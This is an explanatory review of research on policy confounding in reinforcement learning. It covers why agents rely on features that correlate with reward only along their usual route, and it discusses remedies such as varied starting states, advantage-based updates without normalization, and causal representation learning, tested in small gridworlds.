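DQN may have done better because its replay memory still contains early episodes in which the agent wandered into the other lane or reached the door without the key. If so, a smaller memory should make DQN fail too. Suau and colleagues tested this by comparing a memory of 100,000 experiences with one of 10,000. With the smaller memory, DQN's return in the altered Frozen T-Maze declined, and memory size also affected the results in the other two environments.

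The timing fits DQN's exploration schedule, in which the proportion of random actions fell from 100% to zero over the first 20,000 steps. By step 30,000, a memory of the last 10,000 experiences contains nothing from the exploratory period. The larger memory probably never discarded anything, since the reported settings imply that training lasted 100,000 steps. DQN's good results therefore come from an especially favourable case, in which the agent trained on all its past experience. In a task that takes many millions of steps, a memory of ordinary size would eventually lose its early experience too.

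Continued exploration can make up for a small memory. When DQN kept taking random actions 10% of the time, it generalized in the Frozen T-Maze even with the memory of 10,000. PPO's exploration is hard to hold at a fixed rate, so in the PPO experiments the environment instead replaced the agent's action with a random one 20% of the time. With this noise, PPO's return in the altered Frozen T-Maze no longer declined. Random actions also helped in Diversion, but not in Key2Door.

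The measurements from the 2025 version suggest why. In the Frozen T-Maze, one or two stray moves are enough to take the agent out of its lane, so noise often produces the combinations that training lacked. In Key2Door, an agent that starts at location 2 has to move the wrong way at least four times to reach location 6 without the key. If it can only move left or right, replacing 20% of its actions at random still leaves it taking the intended action 90% of the time, because half of the random actions are the intended one. At that rate it has the key on 99.9% of its visits to location 6. The noise therefore changes the agent's path but barely weakens the correlation between its position and having the key. Training needs to put the agent near the door without the key more often, and a designer can arrange that more easily by starting some episodes there.

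More noise would eventually break the correlation, but it can also change which policy is best. An agent that often stumbles should keep away from a cliff edge, for example, even if the shortest path runs along it. Random actions may also be too dangerous for a physical machine.

### Efficient until the route changes

Dropping redundant variables makes sense when memory, computing power or data are limited. A network that can ignore the signal after the first move has a simpler function to learn, and its actions are just as good as long as it stays on its route. But an agent that has settled on one route can't distinguish a variable that never matters from one that matters only on other routes, since its recent data look the same in both cases.

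Suau and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and makes copies. It normally reaches the coffee machine through a corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. One day the corridor is blocked, so it goes to the coffee machine through the printer room and comes back with a copy instead of a coffee. It had learned that being in the printer room means making copies, which was always true in training.

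They call the ability the robot lacks out-of-trajectory generalization, meaning good behaviour on other paths through the same environment. Most research on out-of-distribution generalization deals with environments that differ in some way from those in training, such as an office with a wet floor. The blocked corridor is also a change, but it only sends the robot through a familiar room on a path it could have taken before. The ice in the Frozen T-Maze is similar, since an agent could always have changed lanes by itself. This failure is more troubling than one in a new environment because the agent had the opportunity to learn about these situations and, in PPO's case, had partly done so.

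Suau and colleagues designed the three tiny environments to bring out the effect. They leave open how far it occurs in realistic settings and say they have no complete remedy.

### Earlier signs in larger environments

Several studies of larger environments had already found behaviour that fits this description, though none isolates the cause as cleanly. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 47 levels of the video game *Sonic the Hedgehog*, rewarding them for moving forward. Saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, highlighted the score display and timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and other background objects. The agents could reach the same training reward of 5,000 even when they saw only the score display. A timer can replace a view of the level only if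 the agent plays nearly the same way every time, as in the maze with the clock.

When Song and colleagues covered the display with a black rectangle during training, average reward on unseen levels rose from 1,052 to 1,141 for one network architecture and from 1,130 to 1,250 for another. The standard deviation between runs was 40, so the improvement is probably real. But test reward was still only about a quarter of training reward, so the display accounted for a small part of the agents' difficulty with new levels. The clouds are a less clear case of policy confounding than the timer. Whatever policy the agent follows, the background scrolls as the character moves forward, so much of that correlation comes from the game's design.

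Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, kept the environment fixed and changed only where the agent started. They trained 160 agents to control simulated walking and hopping robots, 10 for each combination of four robots and four types of training. They let one agent take over in the middle of another agent's successful run. Each separately trained agent had learned its own posture, so the one taking over had to recover from an unfamiliar position.

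On the humanoid robot, PPO agents failed in 3.9% of ordinary tests but in 81.6% of takeovers from other PPO agents. Soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method, failed in 0.9% of ordinary tests and 38.0% of takeovers from other SAC agents. On the four-legged robot, which is much harder to knock over, PPO failed in only 3.5% of takeovers.

Suau and colleagues regard these failures as a simple form of policy confounding, in which the agent relies on details of posture that occur only under its own policy. That is plausible, but the takeover test doesn't show that the agents ignored any variable they needed. A humanoid can be in an enormous number of positions, and an agent may never have learned to recover from most of them. The PPO agents in the gridworlds, by contrast, first did well off their usual route and then got worse. SAC's results also show that reusing old experience is not enough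 to prevent these failures in a large environment. Another off-policy method, TD3, failed in 60.5% of takeovers between its own agents.

The accuracy of an agent's predictions can also depend on which actions it usually takes. MuZero, a program from DeepMind, learns a model of its environment from its own play and uses the model to plan. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) compared the model's reward predictions with the actual rewards for every possible short sequence of actions in two control tasks and the game Breakout. The predictions were less accurate for sequences that the agent's policy was unlikely to choose. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the policy became more predictable.

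During normal play, MuZero's policy also guides its search toward familiar actions, where the model is mostly accurate. When He and colleagues removed this guidance and replaced the learned value estimates with simulated play inside the model, planning failed completely in Breakout and in a simulated moon landing, exposing weaknesses in the model that the policy had masked. Here too, a lack of data about rare actions could explain much of the result, even if the model had not dropped any variable.

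### Changing where episodes begin

Lan and colleagues also found a remedy that changes the starting states. During training, they sometimes reset the environment to a state from the agent's own past from which it had once done well. Each time, they drew a few such states at random and chose the one that the current agent rated lowest, which amounts to looking for abilities the agent may have lost. With the same number of training steps, SAC's failure rate in humanoid takeovers from other SAC agents fell from 38.0% to 5.8%. Starting from a randomly drawn past state reduced it only to 19.7%, so the choice of state contributed a lot.

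Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2026), in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, extended this idea to environments the agent has never seen. Their simplest example is a cross-shaped gridworld with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training versions has its own background colour and starting arm. An agent that goes straight to the goal always takes the same action for a given colour, so it can learn to act on the colour and ignore its position. PPO solved all four versions but failed when the background was white. The designer linked each colour to a starting arm, but each colour is linked to a single action only because the agent goes straight to the goal. If it first wandered into the other arms, it would have to use every action with every colour.

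Their method, Explore-Go, does this by beginning each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The agent then treats the state it reaches as its starting point and trains only on what happens afterwards. Because this changes only the starting states, it also works with on-policy methods such as PPO. In the cross-shaped world, agents trained this way coped with the new colour. In a larger gridworld with four connected rooms, the method improved both PPO and DQN on 200 unseen layouts, even though PPO did worse in training.

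Broadening an agent's experience does not always help it generalize. Weltevrede and colleagues compared Explore-Go with DQN agents that explored more throughout training. Those agents saw a larger share of the possible situations, but they did worse on new layouts and their value estimates were less accurate. DQN learns the value of an action partly from its own estimate of the next state's value. That estimate is often wrong in rarely visited places, and fitting wrong values can create new spurious correlations. Explore-Go avoids much of this problem because the agent follows its own policy from the new starting point and learns what that policy achieves. The experiments do not fully separate the benefit of varied experience from the benefit of accurate value estimates, and most of the tasks consist of reaching a place.

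Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, show that a confounded representation can do harm even when nothing outside the agent changes. In their example, the agent usually enters state A and, with a small probability ε, state B. Its representation treats the two as the same. It nearly always takes a safe action, which has the same value in both, so merging them seems harmless. A second action earns +2 in A but −2/ε in B. If the agent discovers the +2 and switches to this action without separating the states, its average reward, ignoring discounting, is

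(1 − ε) × 2 − ε × (2/ε) = −2ε

With ε = 0.1, that is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. Before the switch, the agent tries the second action in A nine times as often as in B, so a small batch of experience may well contain only the good outcome.

Delgrange and colleagues respond by limiting how far each update can change the probability of any action, while also training the representation to predict rewards and next states. Small updates give the agent time to encounter the bad outcome before it depends on the new action. On a set of Atari games, their algorithm matched or exceeded PPO, but game scores do not measure how an agent behaves when something forces it off its usual route.

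Neither Explore-Go nor this algorithm has a reported result on Key2Door. In environments with hidden variables, Explore-Go erases the agent's record of past observations when the exploratory steps end. In the original Key2Door, an agent that picked up the key during those steps would then start the actual episode without knowing that it had the key, so Explore-Go would need to keep the record. The method should suit the 2025 version, where the agent can see whether it has the key.

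## Whether the advantage function restores attention to the key

Explore-Go changes what the agent experiences. In *Breaking Habits*, Suau argues that changing how training weights each action can also make an agent less dependent on its usual route. Training usually weights an action by the total reward that followed it. The alternative is to subtract the average total reward for the agent's situation from that weight.

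His main test uses the 2025 version of Key2Door, where the agent can see whether it has the key. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the door with the key and 0 for reaching it without, and it loses 0.01 with each step.

### Returns and advantages

PPO belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, and the simplest member of that family is REINFORCE. These methods change the network's weights in the direction that increases the expected return J:

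∇J = E[ Q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s) ]

The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the change in the weights that makes action a more likely in state s, and Q(s, a) scales that change. If all returns are positive, every action becomes more likely each time the agent takes it, and good actions end up more likely than bad ones only because their updates are larger.

Most policy-gradient methods replace Q with the advantage:

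A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage is positive if the action is better than the policy's average in that state and negative if it is worse.

Suau asks what happens when V comes from a representation Φ that leaves something out. Suppose Φ keeps only the agent's position. V(Φ(s)) is then an average over all states with that position, weighted by how often the policy visits each one. Q comes from the rewards that the agent actually collects afterwards, so it still depends on the key. The advantage becomes

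A_Φ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(Φ(s))

### Why common cases count for less

Take one combination of state and action, such as "has the key and moves right", and let P be its share of everything the agent does at that position. Let Q̃ be the average value of all the other combinations there, weighted by how often they occur. V is the average over all of them:

V = P · Q + (1 − P) · Q̃

Subtracting this from Q gives Suau's theorem:

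A = Q − P · Q − (1 − P) · Q̃ = (1 − P)(Q − Q̃)

The advantage is therefore the gap between a combination and its alternatives, multiplied by the alternatives' share of cases. It is 1% of the gap for a combination that accounts for 99% of cases, and 99% of the gap for one that accounts for 1%.

If Φ already includes the key, all states in a group have the same values, and P reduces to the probability of the action. Common actions still count for less, but a state's frequency no longer matters.

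The theorem follows from simple algebra and holds for any Φ, as long as Q reflects the full state. Suau points out that it would fail in this form if the network estimating Q ignored the same variables as the value function. The theorem also applies to a value function that has already dropped the key, and the policy need not drop the same variables.

### The numbers at position 6

At position 6, next to the door, the best action is to move right if the agent has the key and left if it doesn't. Suau computed the values for agents that choose the best action with various probabilities, using a V that depends only on position.

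| At position 6 | Q, best action 50% | A, best action 50% | Q, best action 90% | A, best action 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has key, moves right | 1 | 0.305 | 1 | 0.006 |
| Has key, moves left | 0.662 | −0.033 | 0.950 | −0.044 |
| No key, moves right | 0 | −0.695 | 0 | −0.994 |
| No key, moves left | 0.038 | −0.657 | 0.759 | −0.235 |

At 50%, the agent has the key on 83.2% of its visits. The average value of a visit is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.662 = 0.831 with the key and 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.038 = 0.019 without it, so

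V = 0.832 × 0.831 + 0.168 × 0.019 = 0.695

Moving right with the key then has an advantage of 1 − 0.695 = 0.305, and moving right without it has 0 − 0.695 = −0.695. At 90%, the agent almost always has the key, so V is close to the average value with the key, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.950 = 0.995 (the advantages in the table imply 0.994). Moving right with the key now gets a weight of only 0.006, while the rare mistake of moving right without it gets −0.994.

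With Q-values, the weights for these two cases stay at 1 and 0. A case with zero weight adds nothing to the update, so an agent trained on Q-values can walk to the door without the key, receive no reward, and learn nothing directly from the attempt.

The theorem's factor 1 − P, which drops from 0.584 to about 0.10, explains only part of the fall from 0.305 to 0.006. The gap Q − Q̃ shrinks even more, from about 0.52 to about 0.05, because the main alternative is now to step left while holding the key, and a good policy recovers from that with little loss of return.

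The large negative numbers in the 50% column are also easy to misread. Without the key, moving left is correct, yet its advantage is −0.657, nearly as bad as the −0.695 for moving right. The preference for one action over the other depends on the difference between them, 0.038, which is the same for advantages and Q-values. A random agent gains little by moving left without the key because it probably won't go on to fetch the key. By 90% the difference has grown to 0.759, but by then the agent hardly ever visits position 6 without the key.

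### What the agents learned

Suau trained REINFORCE and PPO agents on either Q-values or advantages in Key2Door, the Frozen T-Maze and Diversion, with 10 random seeds per condition. All agents did well on their usual route. In the altered environments, those trained on advantages still did well, but those trained on Q-values did badly. REINFORCE and PPO gave similar results.

To check whether the agents used the key, Suau compared the policy's action probabilities at each position with the key digit on and off. The measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

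D = Σ_a π(a | position, key) · log [ π(a | position, key) / π(a | position, no key) ]

D is zero if the key makes no difference to the agent's behaviour. If the agent moves right 90% of the time with the key and 10% of the time without it, D is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9) ≈ 1.76. A high D shows that the agent relies on the key, but not that it uses the key correctly, because an agent with those two percentages swapped would have the same D.

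Suau took these measurements after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps. The policies trained on advantages depended more on the key than those trained on Q-values. The same pattern held for a hidden variable in the Frozen T-Maze. After 100,000 steps, the agent trained on Q-values largely ignored the signal outside the starting cell, while the agent trained on advantages used it throughout the maze. In Diversion, the agent trained on Q-values had stopped using the row digit by 10,000 steps.

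In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent trained on Q-values settled on the top path after a green signal and the bottom path after a purple one, while the agent trained on advantages kept using a variety of equally short paths. Where such paths overlap, the agent still needs the signal. The advantage may therefore have helped in this maze more by keeping the data varied than by giving extra weight to rare cases. Key2Door has only one shortest route, so this explanation fits it less well.

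### The same gradient on average

There is an obvious objection to all this, which Suau acknowledges: subtracting V does not change the policy gradient. V is one example of a baseline, a quantity subtracted from the return that may depend on the state but not on the action. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the standard proof in one line. For any baseline b(s),

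E[ b(s) · ∇ log π(a | s) ] = b(s) · Σ_a ∇π(a | s) = b(s) · ∇1 = 0

The probabilities of all actions add up to 1, so pushing them all equally has no effect. With unlimited data, Q-values and advantages would therefore produce the same update, so any benefit of advantages must come from real batches being finite.

The numbers for position 6 show how this can happen. Suppose the agent has the key and moves right with probability 0.9, and let θ be the log-odds of moving right. Each move to the right changes θ by 0.1 times its weight, and each move to the left changes it by −0.9 times its weight. The average change per visit is

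with Q-values: 0.9 × 0.1 × 1 − 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.950 = 0.0045

with advantages: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.006 + 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.044 = 0.0045

With Q-values, this small average change in θ is the difference between two much larger contributions, one from right moves and one from left moves. They cancel only if the agent moves left on about one visit in ten. In a batch with ten visits, the agent moves right every time with probability 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%. The Q-values then change θ by a total of 1.0, about 22 times the average for ten visits, while the advantages change it by 0.006.

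Nothing in such a batch distinguishes moving right because the agent has the key from moving right because it is at position 6. A large update toward moving right is therefore likely to make the agent move right more often without the key too. It also makes left moves rarer, so the next batch is more likely to contain none.

In *Beyond variance reduction*, Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this feedback loop before Suau applied it to spurious features. They call a baseline committal if it is so low that nearly every action the agent takes becomes more likely. Training on Q-values amounts to using a baseline of zero, which is very low when most returns are close to 1.

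In one of their experiments, an agent chose among three options worth 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines that produce updates with exactly the same variance, one half a point above and one half a point below the baseline that minimizes it. Some of the 15 runs with the lower baseline settled permanently on the option worth 0.7, while all 15 with the higher one found the best option. In a gridworld of four rooms, agents with low baselines likewise became predictable sooner and tended to get stuck on worse policies.

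This undercuts the usual account of the advantage as a way to reduce variance, and sometimes the advantage even increases it. *ABC* (2026) gives an example with two options worth 1 and 0. If the agent picks the better one with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p)³ without a baseline and p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)² with the exact value as the baseline. At p = 0.9 these are 0.0009 and 0.0576, so the baseline makes the variance 64 times larger. All the learning comes from choosing the better option when there is no baseline, whereas 90% comes from the occasional bad choice when there is one. This is the shift toward rare cases that Suau describes, and here it makes learning much noisier.

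### Preserving what the agent knew

A large weight on rare cases helps only if they occur. At 90%, an agent must visit position 6 roughly 700 times or more to have an even chance of being there at least once without the key. Suau's PPO agents updated on batches of 32 steps, which contain only a few visits to position 6.

In nearly all late batches, then, the agent cannot learn anything from the advantage about being at the door without the key. The advantage can still keep the updates small, so that they don't erase what the network learned earlier, when the agent still wandered. This fits Suau and colleagues' explanation of PPO's decline as forgetting. So the advantage probably preserves reliance on the key more than it restores it.

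Larger batches should help agents trained on Q-values, because they bring the update closer to the exact gradient. They helped PPO in Key2Door and Diversion but made little difference in the Frozen T-Maze. This may be because an agent that has already settled on two separate paths never produces the missing combinations, however many steps it collects.

In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) found a similar limit in simulated auctions, where an agent that bids too low wins nothing and gets a return of zero. These failures contribute nothing to a REINFORCE update by default, but subtracting a positive baseline makes them count against low bids. The baseline made rewards much steadier at one learning rate but did not prevent failed runs at a rate ten times higher. Kumar and colleagues conclude that a baseline can stabilize learning while the agent still sometimes wins,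 but gives it no systematic way to recover once winning bids have practically vanished from the data.

A stronger theoretical result depends on conditions that don't hold in Key2Door. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that when natural policy gradient is used to choose among fixed options, subtracting the value as a baseline keeps the probability of the best option from shrinking to zero. The paper attributes this to less aggressive updates rather than lower variance, since the variance is unbounded with or without the baseline. Its extension to tasks with many states assumes that an episode can begin in any state, but Key2Door training always begins at position 2.

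### Normalization and PPO's earlier failures

PPO already uses advantages by default, yet the PPO agents that Suau and colleagues tested in 2023 failed in all three environments. Suau's explanation is that most PPO implementations normalize the advantages in each batch before the update:

Ã = (A − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean and σ the standard deviation of the advantages in the batch. (Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero.) He suggests that this removes the scaling effect in his theorem. When he trained PPO agents in Key2Door with and without normalization, the normalized ones performed badly when they started next to the door without the key.

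The experiment supports the claim that normalization does harm here, but the harm can't come from removing the differences between cases, because normalization shifts and scales every advantage in a batch by the same amounts. For example, in 100 visits to position 6 by the 90% agent, suppose 99 have an advantage of 0.006 and one, without the key, has −0.994. The mean is −0.004 and the standard deviation about 0.0995, so the normalized values are about 0.10 and −9.95. The rare case still weighs about 99 times as much as each common one.

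Normalization causes trouble in batches without such a case. Suppose the agent has the key on all ten visits and moves right nine times (advantage 0.006) and left once (−0.044). The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is 0.015, so the normalized advantages are 0.33 and −3. Normalization has made the weights in this batch roughly 67 times larger, although the agent had almost nothing left to learn from it. This removes the difference in scale between uninformative and informative batches.

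Qi, Zhou and Lee (2026), in *Best Practice Critic Optimization*, reached a similar diagnosis with language models. As a policy approaches the optimum, its advantages and updates should shrink, but dividing by σ keeps the updates large and amplifies noise. Subtracting μ can also turn a small positive advantage negative, so training discourages an action that was better than average. They trained a small model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve. Removing normalization left the training reward about the same but improved results on a separate mathematics contest. On a dataset of about 40,000 problems, the gain was modest, which they attribute to training that had not fully converged.

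*Part I* (2025), a study of training methods for language-model reasoning, also identifies the division by σ as the critical step. Training is stable with or without the division when rewards vary more, but when nearly all rewards are alike, σ becomes tiny and the updates become too large. The rewards of an agent that has mastered Key2Door are an extreme case of this.

Normalization may have an additional effect in Suau's experiments, where the PPO agents received a small bonus (coefficient 0.01) for keeping their actions random. Normalization enlarges the part of the update that comes from reward and leaves the bonus unchanged, so a normalized agent should end up with a less random policy. The experiments don't separate this from the effect of larger updates.

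Turning normalization off can hurt performance in other tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that normalization, unlike subtracting V, changes the direction of the exact gradient but often improves training. In *SeeUPO* (2026), language-model agents scored 60.8% on average across two benchmarks with normalization over the batch and 47.1% without it. These scores measure how well the agents did their tasks, not which features they relied on, so they don't contradict Suau's result. But they suggest that a designer might have to give up some performance to get the benefit he describes.

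Suau's evidence comes from the same three purpose-built gridworlds, and he draws no conclusions about larger environments. He also stresses that advantages do not guarantee a causal representation. No replication or direct reply appears to have been published, although each training run took less than five minutes on a laptop.

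## Training an agent to represent the hidden key or the true cause

Varied starting points, random actions and unnormalized advantages all leave the network to form its own representation. Other methods train the representation directly to contain the variable that matters, and researchers have tried three of these in gridworlds with keys. One predicts the future, another looks for evidence against a causal model, and the third searches for an event that links the agent's behaviour to its return.

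### Merging histories that predict the same future

Zhang, Lipton and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments*, taught agents to remember a key by training them to predict what they would see next. The goal is a representation made of causal states, a term from the study of random processes. Two histories h and h′ (records of past observations and actions) belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that follows:

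P(future | h) = P(future | h′)

An agent at the door with the key should expect a different future from one without it, so their histories belong to different causal states. If two agents reached the key by different routes and now stand in the same place, their histories belong to the same causal state. Zhang and colleagues prove that grouping histories this way essentially meets Suau and colleagues' condition for a Markov representation.

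The method begins with a recurrent network that compresses the history into a vector. Two other networks use this vector and the chosen action to predict the next observation and the next reward, and all three learn from the prediction errors. An optional step groups the vectors into the fewest clusters that still predict well, so that histories with the same predictions share a cluster. A DQN then learns action values from the vectors or clusters instead of the raw observations.

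In the two test gridworlds, the agent cannot see whether it has the key. It earns 0.5 for picking up the key and 1 for going through the door, and loses 0.1 per step. The best possible scores are 0.5 in layout 1 and 0.3 in layout 2, for routes of 10 and 12 steps. The table gives average scores over 10 random seeds, after 1,000 training episodes.

| Method and input | Layout 1 | Layout 2 |
|---|---|---|
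| DQN on learned vectors | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DQN on merged states | 0.50 | −0.17 |
| Shortest-path planning on merged states | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| DQN on the true state, including the key | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| DQN on the history of observations | −0.91 | 0.23 |
| Recurrent DQN | −9.75 | −5.63 |
| DQN on the current observation | −9.46 | −9.48 |

With the learned vectors, DQN found the optimal policy in all 10 seeds. It did worse with the merged states in layout 2. A planning algorithm still found the best route using those states, so they probably represented the key and DQN failed to use them well.

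The recurrent DQN also has a memory, but it learns what to remember only from reward. An agent that wandered for 100 steps without opening the door would score about −10. The DQN's memory gets little useful feedback until the agent has carried the key to the door several times, whereas a predictive network gets feedback at every step. This difference probably explains much of the gap, though 1,000 episodes is a short training run and a longer one might have narrowed it.

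This experiment tests memory and does not break a correlation. A causal state also keeps any visible feature that helps predict later observations, even if that feature does not affect reward. In the grass-sand maze, the representation would keep the floor, and a DQN trained on that representation could still follow the floor.

Policy confounding also remains possible, because the predictive network learns from the agent's own experience. Zhang and colleagues' proof that their representation captures the true causal features assumes that the agent's actions in training have disturbed every underlying variable. An agent that has settled on one route through Key2Door does not meet that condition.

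*Learning Causal States Under Partial Observability and Perturbation* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2025) presents a more recent version that adds a diffusion model, a kind of network that learns to remove noise. In six simulated robot tasks with noisy and incomplete observations, the method raised returns by at least 14.18% over the alternatives. Those tests corrupt the observations at random, which is a different problem from a clean but misleading cue.

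### Rewarding an agent for disproving its causal model

Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020), in *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, studied a false link between keys and health. Their agent loses health at every step and regains it by eating food. It also collects keys, and each key disappears when the agent opens a chest with it for a reward.

A separate program builds a causal graph from records of the agent's behaviour. It uses linear regression to predict each variable from all variables one step earlier, with a penalty that pushes small weights toward zero. The large weights become the arrows of the graph.

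They used three environments:

- Environment A is a 5 × 5 grid with randomly placed items.
- Environment B has a fixed map on which the agent must collect the key before the food.
- Environment C is a 10 × 10 grid with the food near the key and the chest far away.

In B and C, the agent usually has a key when it eats, and the program concludes that keys improve health.

The key helps the program predict health, even though the program can also see food, because Volodin and colleagues added noise that sometimes makes food appear in an empty cell. The agent nearly always has a key when it really eats, so "food and a key" predicts health better than "food" alone.

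They analyse a simplified case in which the record of the true cause is wrong with probability p, while the shortcut fails in a fraction q of cases. The regression prefers the shortcut when q is smaller than p. With p = 5% and q = 2%, for example, it makes fewer errors by using the shortcut, and more data from the same policy would not change that. A policy that deliberately sought out the exceptions could raise q to 100%, while p would stay at 5%. Volodin and colleagues therefore define the correct graph G* as the one with the smallest prediction error L under whichever policy is worst for it:

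G* = arg min_G max_π L_π(G)

In practice they approximate this with a loop. A random policy collects data, the program fits a graph, and the graph determines a new reward. A PPO agent trains on that reward, and its experience joins the data for the next graph. They compared three rewards:

- The Loss reward is the graph's total squared prediction error, so the agent earns more where the graph is wrong.
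- The Edge reward tests one arrow. For an arrow from keys to health, it is the number of keys minus the health level, which encourages the agent to have keys while its health is low.
- The Node reward encourages the agent to bring one variable to a chosen value, such as zero keys, while otherwise behaving much as before.

To expose the false link, the agent has to use up its key on a chest and then eat. In environment A, random behaviour was enough to find the correct graph. Without the new rewards, the program almost never found it in B and never found it in C. With them, it succeeded more often, and in B the median number of episodes needed fell as the number of Loss or Edge interventions rose. The Loss reward worked best in B, probably because it doesn't require choosing the right arrow or variable to test. These results come from only 10 runs per setting.

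Volodin and colleagues measured whether the graph was correct, not how well an agent performed with it. They trained their agent to disprove the graph, and a different policy would still have to use the corrected graph to act. They also designed the variables by hand, so the method can remove a false arrow between "keys" and "health" but can't discover that having a key is a variable worth tracking.

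### Finding an event that carries a policy's effect

Herlau and Larsen (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning of Causal Variables Using Mediation Analysis*, trained a network to find such a variable on its own. They used DoorKey, a gridworld in which the agent must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. The agent sees the whole grid.

The network learns a binary variable Z, which is 1 if a certain event happens at some point in the episode. Nobody specifies the event. One policy, π_a, is trained to reach the goal. Another, π_b, is trained to make the event happen, after which π_a takes over. If Y is the return, the network chooses Z to maximize

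NIE = (E[Y | Z = 1, π_a] − E[Y | Z = 0, π_a]) × (P(Z = 1 | π_b) − P(Z = 1 | π_a))

NIE stands for natural indirect effect, the part of a policy's effect on return that passes through Z. The first bracket is large if episodes with the event have higher returns than episodes without it. The second is large if an agent that aims for the event can make it happen more often than π_a does. Déletang and colleagues' calculation for the key and the open door has the same form.

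The product rules out some useless choices of Z. If Z meant "reached the goal", the first bracket would be as large as possible, but π_b would have the same task as π_a and could do no better, so the second bracket would be about zero. If Z meant "touched the left wall", π_b could easily achieve it, but touching the wall would have little to do with success.

To see what the second bracket adds, Herlau and Larsen also trained a Z solely to distinguish successful from unsuccessful episodes. The table shows averages over 10 training runs, each tested on 200 random grids.

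| Z trained to | Success when Z = 1 | Success when Z = 0 | Z = 1 under π_b | Success with π_a alone | Success with π_b, then π_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize the NIE | 41% | 0% | 79% | 24% | 30% |
| Predict success | 56% | 13% | 27% | 23% | 24% |

These figures imply that the NIE variable was 1 in about 59% (24/41) of episodes under π_a, so π_b raised this by about 20 percentage points. The variable trained to predict success separated good and bad episodes slightly better, but π_b could hardly influence it. It apparently combined several features of the grid that the agent couldn't bring about together. The NIE variable mostly corresponded to opening the door.

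The gain in success from 24% to 30% is small. A more basic limitation, as Herlau and Larsen point out, is that π_a has to be imperfect for the method to find anything. If π_a already opened the door in every episode, the second bracket would be zero. The method may therefore help an agent that is still learning the task, but not one that has mastered it and may be relying on the wrong feature.

The first bracket also compares episodes in which the event happened without intervention. Suppose an agent following π_a tends to step on a harmless floor plate on its way from the door to the goal. Stepping on the plate would then correlate with success, and π_b could easily be trained to do it, so the plate could get a high NIE without affecting the return. Déletang and colleagues avoided this by setting the key by hand. Herlau and Larsen instead assume a causal diagram with no common cause of Z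 and Y apart from the choice of policy.

### Hiding the unwanted features

A designer who knows which features are spurious can remove them from the agent's input. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests this with a method called CausalPPO on CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Four numbers describe the cart and pole, and eight added numbers indicate the best action during training but become noise in the test. Ordinary PPO receives all twelve numbers, while CausalPPO receives only the first four.

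With the standard pole, ordinary PPO's return fell from 416 in training conditions to 15 in the test, while CausalPPO scored 500 in both. With a pole three times as heavy, ordinary PPO's return fell from 490 to 14, while CausalPPO scored 346 and 347.

CausalPPO's scores stay stable because the test changes only the eight added numbers, which its network never receives. The experiment shows how badly PPO can fail when it has access to a shortcut, and that PPO can learn the task without one. It doesn't show that CausalPPO can identify a causal feature, because its designers did that before training began.

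Training performance doesn't show whether the designer hid the right features from the agent. *Disentangling Recognition and Decision Regrets in Image-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows this in 3 × 3 mazes with a key and a locked door. In training, the colour of the key and door depends on where the door is. In the test, both are always grey. Three agents performed almost perfectly in training, but only the one that couldn't see the colours did well in the test. The agent that couldn't see the door failed because it had learned to infer the door's location from the colour. The agent that saw everything also failed.

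Hiding features also can't fix Key2Door, because the agent needs its position to navigate. The agent has to stop using position in place of the key, and no choice of inputs can make it do that.

Reducing a model's reliance on a cue without hiding it also usually requires knowing what the cue is. Yang and colleagues describe a measure from supervised learning that groups examples by correct answer and spurious cue, then compares the error in the worst group with the average error. Researchers must identify the cue before they can form these groups. If the correlation is perfect, as with the lamp and the lock, the training data also contains no examples from the most informative groups, those in which the usual pairing of cue and answer is broken.

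### Methods that do not need causal labels

Every method needs some information that distinguishes causal features from spurious ones. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) proves a version of this for a class of supervised learning problems. If the spurious features relate to the correct answer in the same way in every training environment, no amount of data can identify the features whose relation to the answer is stable. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that causal reinforcement learning needs additional assumptions or prior knowledge to get beyond correlations. The recent methods differ mainly in where they get this information.

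*Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to learn causes by setting variables. The motivating example is a door that opens when pushed, but only if it is unlocked. A single causal graph can't represent this well, so the model learns several graphs and a rule for when each applies, without needing labels for which situations are "locked".

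The model estimates the probability that each possible arrow exists. The agent earns a reward for intervening in states where the existence of arrows is uncertain. This uncertainty is measured by entropy, which is 1 bit for an arrow with probability 0.5 and 0.08 bits at 0.99. After setting a variable, the program checks whether the other variables changed in a way it wouldn't otherwise have predicted, and adjusts the arrows accordingly.

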